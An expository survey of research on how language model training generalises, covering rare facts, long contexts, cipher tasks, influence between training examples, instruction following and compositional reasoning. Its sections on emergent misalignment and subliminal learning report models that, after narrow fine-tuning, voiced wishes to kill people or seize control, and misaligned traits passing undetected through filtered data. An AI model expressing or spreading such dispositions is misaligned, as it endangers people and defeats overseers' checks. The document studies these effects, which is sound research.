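In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall depends on frequency by counting how often the training text supported the answer to a quiz question. For "Where was Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents in a sample they checked by hand held information relevant to the question.

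People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again after deleting every document that supported a chosen set of answers. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many supporting documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model had mostly failed them too.

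Accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ parameters to do well on them from memory. Giving the model a relevant paragraph to read worked much better and removed the disadvantage of rare facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition by training models on invented biographies, so they could control how often each fact appeared. They counted each statement of a fact, usually in new words, as one exposure. They measured each fact in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify it. A birth date drawn from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days takes about 16 bits. After 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. After 1,000 exposures they stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up the equivalent of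 8 parameters. They trained the models with a version of Adam, and the models still needed repetition, so Adam's rescaling does not remove that need.

How well a model learns a fact depends on the rest of its training text as well as on the number of exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on text with seven tokens of junk for every useful token. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they had without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models that had seen each fact 100 times without junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

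These results come from older or very small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is the broadest measurement of current ones, testing 201 models on questions in seven grades of obscurity. On the 93 open models used to set the scale, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models were not clearly more accurate than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). The expected gain would have been 1.29 points a month if models' efficiency at storing facts had improved as much as their efficiency at reasoning.

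The most capable models recall more obscure facts than their predecessors. Li regularly asked new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but gave false names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. But for computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the person's field and one real piece of their work.

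Li's test builds in some of the link between size and accuracy, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Li also grades obscurity by substitutes for frequency, such as page views and citations, because most developers don't publish their training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, has the same problem. It takes its frequencies from a public collection of text and treats the results only as associations.

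Reviews published in 2026 report that larger models still have this problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge despite better average performance. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports the same pattern, though the studies it cites for larger models date from 2023 and 2024. In its own results, however, facts that occur exactly once in the training data were positively associated with scientific discovery by models, so a single exposure may be of some use even when it is too little for reliable recall.

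### Long distances between words

Long distances between tokens are also rarer than short ones. To use earlier text, a transformer compares the current token with each token before it, and the comparison depends on how far apart they are. In a window of 2,048 tokens, there are 2,047 pairs at a distance of 1 but only one pair at a distance of 2,047. Even if every document filled the window, distances of 1,024 or more would account for only a quarter of all pairs.

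Real documents are often shorter. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that these distances made up less than 20% of the total in a widely used collection of training text, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. The usual method of encoding position has no separate weights for each distance, so every weight involved gets plenty of gradient, but very little of it comes from distant pairs.

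An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one with a context window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. At regular intervals during training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a long text and checked whether each model could find at least two. The model with the longer window could handle 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. The two models matched closely when compared by how often each distance between tokens had occurred in training. Both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times.

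They then improved existing models without any training, by replacing the rare distances with common ones. In a window of nine tokens, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If 6, 7 and 8 are too rare, the method changes the distances to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small constant to the shifted ones so that nearby tokens stay distinct. This raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on tests with long texts. As with the repair of glitch tokens, the models already had the skill and could use it once the input was familiar.

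Llama 3.1 70B was trained on context windows of 128,000 tokens but worked well only up to about 64,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats that example and adds one from GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in newer models.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Frequency also affects tasks that have a fixed procedure and one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to carry out. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when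 the shift was 12.

That answer is wrong but fluent, which fits a second pattern that McCoy and colleagues found. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable English text and 13% when it was improbable. On reversing a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. The model had been trained to give high probability to common sequences, and that tendency interfered with decoding and reversing.

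A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, a much rarer task.

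Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so two of the tasks were made harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than ciphers with a shift of 12 when the hidden message was improbable. Even where accuracy was equal, as with the acronyms, o1 wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on how probable the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

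The newest evidence of this kind dates from early 2025, so it can't show how much of the effect remains in 2026 models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, handled a cipher with a shift of 3. It decoded a message correctly after a long chain of reasoning that often expressed doubt about the answer because the text "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a message, it worked through the steps correctly but gave the wrong final answer. A single query proves little, but the failure fits the pattern that McCoy and colleagues found, because an encoded message is always an improbable string of letters.

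## How training on some inputs changes behaviour on others

Text in a cipher with a shift of 12 is so rare in training data that most of what a model does with it must come from training on other inputs. A training step adjusts weights that many inputs share, so it changes the model's outputs on all of them. For a small step, a short formula gives the size of the change on each input.

### One step, seen from another input

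Let f(x) be a model's output on input x. The loss on x depends on the parameters only through this output, so a training step on x changes the parameters by

−η × ∂L/∂f(x) × ∇f(x)

Here ∂L/∂f(x) is how fast the loss rises as the output rises, and ∇f(x) lists how fast the output on x rises with each parameter. On another input x′, a small change in the parameters changes the output by roughly the dot product of that change with ∇f(x′). Combining the two gives

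change in f(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) ∂L/∂f(x)

where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x). K is large and positive when the outputs on x and x′ depend on the same parameters in the same way.

In a linear model, ∇f(x) is x, so K is the dot product of the two inputs. Suppose a step with a learning rate of 0.1 trains the model on x = (1, 0), where its output is 2 below the target. With the squared loss used earlier, ∂L/∂f(x) is −2, and the outputs change as follows.

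| Input x′ | K(x′, x) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.2 |

The formula uses only the error on x, so if the output on (0.6, 0.8) was already right, the step makes it wrong by 0.12. Later training can damage older skills in this way. The output on (0, 1) does not change because that input is at right angles to the training input, like the idle directions in the linear models above.

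The formula is exact for a linear model, because K doesn't depend on the weights. In a deeper network K does depend on them, so the formula is only approximate. For example, the model f(x) = abx has two weights that multiply each other. If a = b = 1 and we train it on input 1 with target 3, the output starts at 1, so the error is again −2, and K is a² + b² = 2. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.4, but both weights move to 1.2 and the output rises by 0.44, to 1.44. With η = 0.5, the formula predicts an output of exactly 3, but both weights move to 2 and the output overshoots to 4.

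Smaller steps shrink this error, but K still changes as the weights change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows that one example's influence on another can change sign during training. While a model is learning to tell animals from plants, training on dogs improves its performance on sparrows. Training on dogs hurts that performance most later, when the model is learning to tell mammals from birds. To check that these influences were real, the researchers retrained the model several times, leaving out particular examples for a short period. The loss changed more when they left the examples out at the peak of their measured influence than at other times. The one-step formula therefore can't predict a whole training run from the values of K at the start.

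### What the rule predicts for language models

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied this kind of analysis to language models. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the derivation and begins with a simpler case, a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network gives each digit a probability, and its error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" and lowers the probabilities of the other digits. After one such step, Ren found that the probability of "4" also rose on an image of a 9, which looks rather like a 4, while the predictions on an image of a 0 barely changed.

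Ren also measured K between the digits over 1,000 passes through the data. After about 30 passes, the size of K still changed a great deal, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. Small influences could therefore add up in the same direction over many steps.

This influence can make a network's prediction for a training example more accurate than the example's label. Ren tracked a network's predictions on mislabelled examples during training. They first moved towards the true answer, because of similar examples with correct labels, and only later towards the wrong label. Ren then trained a second network on a running average of the first network's predictions instead of on the labels. On an image dataset with 20% of its labels scrambled, the second network scored 40.8% on a clean test set, compared with 30.5% for ordinary training. Part of that gain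 came from stopping the first network's training early, which alone raised the score to 36.6%.

Ren fine-tuned several small language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and tracked the probabilities the models gave to various other responses to 500 of those prompts. Rewordings of the trained response became more probable at first and less probable later. Ren explains this as two opposing effects. K is large between a response and its rewordings, so training on the response also makes the rewordings more probable. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so making the trained response more probable also lowers the probability of all the others. The first effect weakens as the model becomes confident of the trained response. Ungrammatical responses, which share little with the trained one, became less probable throughout, as this explanation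 predicts.

A more worrying result is that when the training data contained a response to question B, that response also became steadily more probable as an answer to question A. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations in which the model uses phrases or facts from one answer in another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and their measurements don't establish that the model often gives such responses, because a long response can become many times more probable and still almost never appear.

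Because probabilities must add up to 1, training that pushes one response down can also make others less likely. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and one large training step pushes the least likely one down. The step raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, so the leading response's score rises most. With a learning rate of 1 on the scores, the probabilities become 83%, 14% and 2%. The middle response becomes less likely even though training didn't target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect". They use it to explain why even preferred responses can become less probable when developers run direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, for too long.

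### Training data that leave behaviour open

How training changes behaviour on other inputs also depends on the path a particular run takes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the random choice of examples for each step.

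The 100 models had almost identical accuracy on new questions from the same collection, between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the two sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how, on a related set of sentences, the good runs used grammar while the bad runs treated each sentence more or less as a bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the two kinds of run ended in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. SGD mostly moves downhill, so a run that has settled into one basin is unlikely to cross into the other.

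This result makes it hard to infer a model's competence from its training data. All 100 runs used the same examples, but some models handled many of the swapped sentences and others handled none. The data did too little to favour using grammar, so small chance differences in training determined whether a model used it.

In reinforcement learning, the training data doesn't always determine what goal a system learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent could still get through the level, but it would miss the coin and carry on to the end.

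In every training level, the agent reached the coin and the end of the level together, so the reward was the same whichever one it was pursuing. Its skill at moving through levels carried over because every training level had required it. "Collects the coin" and "goes to the end" both correctly described what training had rewarded, just as "adds two numbers" and a quus-like rule both described the four sums in the earlier example.

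Agents missed the coin less often when the researchers placed it at random in some training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that modest variety in the coin's position was enough to prevent it. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was, including in the first 80%, where they had never encountered one during training.

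*CoinRun* (2023) found the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Many levels of one kind are therefore no substitute for varied ones. It also reports that a different learning method led an agent to pursue the coin. That agent kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, but received no information about rewards there.

### Instruction following without instruction training

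Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that does not appear in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned a new skill, or it may now use a skill from pre-training more often. The second explanation is more likely if the original model shows the same behaviour when given a suitable prompt, or if the fine-tuning data are too narrow to have taught the skill.

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on pairs of instructions and responses, because a model that has only been pre-trained may continue a question with more questions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned models on responses alone, a method called response tuning, and the models still learned to follow instructions.

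To follow instructions, models might only have to learn what good responses look like in general. Researchers tested this idea by fine-tuning models on one narrow task, such as writing poems or recipes from titles or solving school maths problems, where the responses would be bad answers to most questions. This training also led the models to follow instructions on other subjects, rather than produce a poem or a calculation whatever the prompt, or break down into low-quality text.

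Fine-tuning on poems probably made the model more likely to respond instead of continuing the prompt, while pre-training supplied the knowledge of what response would fit. The poems contain almost no information about how to answer a chemistry question, but pre-training text contains both that information and many questions followed by their answers. The one-step formula suggests how fine-tuning on poems could have this effect on chemistry questions. Prompts for poems and prompts about chemistry both come just before a response, so the model may use some of the same parameters to begin both responses. Fine-tuned models handled strangely split words in a similar way.

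The absence claim fails here if it covers only fine-tuning, because the model can do something that fine-tuning never exercised. It is much more plausible if it covers all of the model's training, because pre-training exercised question answering many times.

### Emergent misalignment

The same kind of spread can be harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that they had picked after seeing interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

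In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights. They trained two versions of each public model, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Because almost any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less well behaved, they counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 10. For the sentence beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

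Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect again in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Of the 12 public models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. DeepSeek's average score fell by 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other, and Qwen's fell by 1.02 and 1.21. Three more models showed the effect with only one seed, so chance plays a part here too.

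Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training, which ran for about 40 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task and left no statistically significant difference in misalignment from the model trained on secure code. A smaller shift could already have begun, and there is some evidence that it had. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one, though the early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than its secure-code counterpart.

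Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a way to train on the narrow task without causing misalignment. They found no strong case of a better-aligned model with equally low training loss. This is compatible with the results on early stopping, since a model can write insecure code well before its loss stops falling. But it suggests that the last reductions in loss may be hard to get without the misalignment.

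Other recent work suggests the effect is less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson (2025) that found misalignment in well under 1% of answers from public models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers could induce misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but small features of the data strongly affected the result. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, mostly because of differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

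Where the effect does occur, fine-tuning almost certainly didn't create the competence behind it. A model can learn to describe a revenge attack from the stories and news in its pre-training data, but not from a few thousand pieces of code. Afonin and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Schreiber and Goldstein, provide more direct evidence. They found that harmful medical or security examples in the prompt alone made models give misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, even though a prompt doesn't change any weights. Insecure code in the prompt had no such effect, so the evidence for code is less direct.

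Measurements inside the models support this view. Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the internal activity in overlapping ways on the training prompts and the test questions, as one would expect if K between them were not close to zero. However, *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment, so it is too early to attribute the misalignment to one particular mechanism.

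Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as erosion of the alignment that earlier training had given the models. Models that were initially better aligned lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60), although they note that this may reflect how sensitive those models are to any fine-tuning. On this account, the models had already learned to produce text of this kind in pre-training, later training made it rare, and training on insecure code made it common again.

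### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the data has a visible connection to the result, since insecure code may harm whoever uses it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case with no visible connection. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This "student" preferred owls more strongly than it had before fine-tuning. A control student, trained on numbers from the model without the owl prompt, showed no comparable rise.

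Misalignment spread in the same way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers became misaligned even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment also spread through the teacher's reasoning about maths problems, even though the researchers kept only correct and well-behaved examples. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and asked language models to look for the hidden trait, but neither method reliably found it.

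They also proved a theorem that explains part of the result, and the one-step formula leads to it quickly. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that a little training moves the teacher's by Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·Δ. A step that trains the student to match the teacher on x moves the student's parameters by

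η (∇f(x)·Δ) ∇f(x)

The dot product of this step with Δ is η(∇f(x)·Δ)². A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or doesn't move at all if ∇f(x) is at right angles to Δ. This is true for any input x, even one unrelated to what the teacher learned.

A linear model with two weights shows why the shared start matters. The teacher starts at (0, 0), and one step on input (1, 1) with target 2 takes it to (0.2, 0.2), where its output on that input is 0.4. The student is trained only on the input (1, 0), with the teacher's output of 0.2 as the target. If the student also starts at (0, 0), a step at η = 0.1 takes it to (0.02, 0), and its output on (1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.02, towards the teacher's. If the student instead starts at (0.5, −0.5), its output on (1, 1) is again 0, but its output on (1, 0) is 0.5, which is too high. The same training takes it to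 (0.47, −0.5), and its output on (1, 1) falls to −0.03, away from the teacher's.

The theorem covers a single small step, and it doesn't determine how large the effect will be after many steps on a language model. Cloud and colleagues' experiments did fit the theorem, since numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the only different models that influenced each other, and the researchers think OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

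Later experiments suggest how the numbers pass on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed this direction from a teacher with the usual prompt, its numbers had almost no effect on students. When they added the direction to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers passed on the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the numbers a biased model chooses depend on accidental details of its internal structure. If so, training on those numbers could produce the same bias only in a student with the same structure.

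### How much subliminal learning depends on the set-up

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each table of weights. A number called the rank limits how complex this correction can be. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights directly.

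The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues had trained the student with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which names the model. When they left this instruction out during testing, the share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. For the cat and eagle preferences, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the instruction restored most of the effect.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training all the weights, and with plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. They used Pythia-160M, which had only been pre-trained and is far smaller than the models Nief and colleagues tested. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect in every model, though it may be in those larger ones.

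Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested whether the teacher and student have to start from the same model. They used families of small models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the pre-training text separately. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table gives the median rise over their controls for those students only.

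| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
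| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared starting model isn't necessary. The theorem shows only that a shared start is enough for one small step, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the effect is much weaker between different models. In OLMo, sharing the random starting weights made little difference unless the pre-training text was also the same.

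There must therefore be some signal that different models can use, possibly how often each number occurs. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no other pattern. Between copies of the same model, the random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of instruction-tuned models had found that related changes, such as shuffling the numbers, removed most of the effect.

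The teacher also passes on something cruder than a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers alone and then examined how they represented images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images had moved closer to the teacher's trait, such as an animal or a colour. This happened whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or had only been told to think about it. The teacher's attitude did affect what the students wrote. When the teacher loved crimson, students named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it.

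Cloud and colleagues' paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and it is still unclear how more complex traits might spread.

In these experiments, the student gains a tendency to use a competence it already had. The teacher is often the original model with a sentence added to its prompt, so that model could talk like an owl lover before any fine-tuning.

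### A skill from data that never exercised it

One experiment by Cloud and colleagues can't be explained in this way. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then used it as the teacher for a student that started from the same random weights. The student's training data contained no images of digits and left out the teacher's scores for the ten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's other outputs, but afterwards it could classify handwritten digits.

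This student had no pre-training that could have taught it about digits, so training built the skill. Its own training data had not exercised the skill under any natural description, since they contained neither the inputs nor the answers. The absence claim is therefore false even for a model's entire training, if "entire training" means the examples the model itself was trained on.

The teacher, though, had learned the skill through ordinary training on digits, and its outputs carried information about the resulting changes in its weights. A defender of the absence claim could count the teacher's training as part of the student's. The claim would then be consistent with this experiment, but checking it for a particular model would also require knowing what the models that produced its training data were trained on.

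## When skills learned separately can be combined

A model can learn two facts equally well in training and still be unable to use them together. For example, answering "Where was Ilse's husband born?" requires the husband's name and then his birthplace. A single fact or skill like these is a primitive, and composition means using two or more primitives to reach one answer. Composition is a hard case for the absence claim because a combined question may never have appeared in training, even though the model was trained on every fact needed to answer it.

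Whether a model can combine skills it learned separately is difficult to study when it was trained on internet text, because the combined answer may already be in that text. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers from scratch on facts about an invented world.

### Two facts in one question

The world had 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which makes 40,000 facts. For example, one fact might be that Ilse's husband is Tomas, and another that Tomas's birthplace is Turin. A two-step question gives the model an entity and two relations, such as "Ilse, husband, birthplace". The model must answer "Turin" directly, without first writing "Tomas", the bridge between the two facts.

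Wang and colleagues randomly split the 40,000 facts into two groups, one with 95% of them and the other with 5%. The models trained on every fact individually. They also trained on about 274,000 two-step questions, all built from the larger group's facts, so the smaller group's facts never appeared in combination during training.

After about 14,000 steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the larger group. When Wang and colleagues kept training, accuracy on the new questions continued to rise and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. On two-step questions built from the smaller group, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, and neither a larger model nor a larger world of the same kind changed that.

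The delay probably occurs because two ways of fitting the data compete. A model that memorises has to store 40,000 facts and 274,000 two-step answers. A model that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay favours the more compact solution in the long run. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as did more two-step questions per fact. At 18 questions per fact instead of about 7, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

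### Why the second fact needs its own copy

A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, and while it computes one output, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. Wang and colleagues traced the computation in an eight-layer model by translating its internal states into words and swapping states between runs to see which swaps changed the answer. The first five layers used "Ilse" and "husband" to find Tomas, and the last three combined Tomas with "birthplace" to find Turin.

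Suppose training included Tomas's birthplace only as a single fact. The model stores it in the lower layers, where it looks up single facts. When someone asks where Ilse's husband was born, the lower layers identify him as Tomas, but by then the computation has passed the place where his birthplace is stored. The model would need a second copy in the upper layers, and nothing in training put one there.

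A training question about the birthplace of Ada's brother, who is also Tomas, would have helped. Its gradient would have favoured storing a copy of his birthplace in the upper layers, which the model could then have used to answer the question about Ilse's husband. This explains why new combinations worked for the larger group. It also fits the failures on the smaller group, where Wang and colleagues found that the internal state after the fifth layer still held the right bridge. The first lookup had therefore worked, and the failure was in the second.

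Training had exercised the fact about Tomas and the upper layers separately, but it had never exercised the fact in the upper layers. Counting which parts of the network received gradients would not reveal this gap.

### Why comparison succeeds

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare entities, for example to output whether Tomas is younger or older than Ada. This task also requires two facts. They again used some facts (90%) in training comparisons and presented the other 10% only individually. After long training, the model could also compare entities using the facts it had only seen individually.

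Comparison is different because the model doesn't need Tomas's age to look up Ada's. The lower layers find both ages at the same time, at different positions in the input, and the upper layers then compare them. One copy of each fact is enough, and training on single facts already put that copy in the lower layers. The experiment had only 20 possible values, or 400 ordered pairs, so the training comparisons could easily include every pair of values the upper layers would later receive.

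A harder version withheld the ages of some entities from training and gave the model only 3% of the possible comparisons between these entities and others. The model scored 99.3% when comparing two of these entities with each other, and it could also state most of the withheld ages correctly. The training comparisons had constrained the ages, and storing an age for each entity was a compact way to fit all the comparisons.

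### Running the same layers twice

If the model fails to combine facts because they are stored in the wrong layers, a natural fix is to let it use the same layers more than once. Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of a model the same weights as the lower four. This model did learn to combine facts that it had seen only individually in training, though much later than it learned new combinations of facts it had already been trained to combine.

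In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more fully with a block of four layers that could run several times in a row, using the same kind of world and 95:5 split. With one run of the block, accuracy on the smaller group's facts stayed at zero. With two runs, the model learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four runs it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two runs of the block, never learned to combine them.

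A looped model can also handle longer chains than any in its training. When Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 facts, the model that had run its block eight times in training could follow chains of up to 19 when it ran the block more times at test time, though too many runs made its answers worse again. In another experiment, a model took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn the rule on chains of up to four facts, but only a few thousand more to extend it to each further link.

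He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether looped models like these have learned composition in general. Their models shared weights across layers and had already learned to combine facts they had seen only separately. The researchers then taught the models 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the two-step questions that could be answered from the old facts.

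The models could use a new fact as the first step of a question almost as soon as they had learned it. When the new fact was the second step, they failed, even though their middle layers had computed the correct answer to the first. To use new facts as the second step, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts with others.

Weight sharing therefore removes the need for a second copy of the new fact, because the second run uses the same weights that store it. But the model learned the fact from questions in which "Tomas" entered the network as a word. In a two-step question, the second run instead receives the internal state that the first run produced for Tomas, and the lookup may not work on that state. This would account for the failure, though He and colleagues did not establish that it is the cause.

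They also shortened the training by adding questions that used the smaller group's facts in both positions, with practised facts as partners, so that both groups got about equal practice. The models could then combine the smaller group's facts with each other after 300,000 steps instead of a million, and their internal states passed through the bridge as before. When the extra questions covered only the second position, accuracy also rose, but the models reached their answers without finding the bridge, and later could not combine new facts at all. High accuracy on new combinations is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to work through the steps.

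### Two-step questions in large language models

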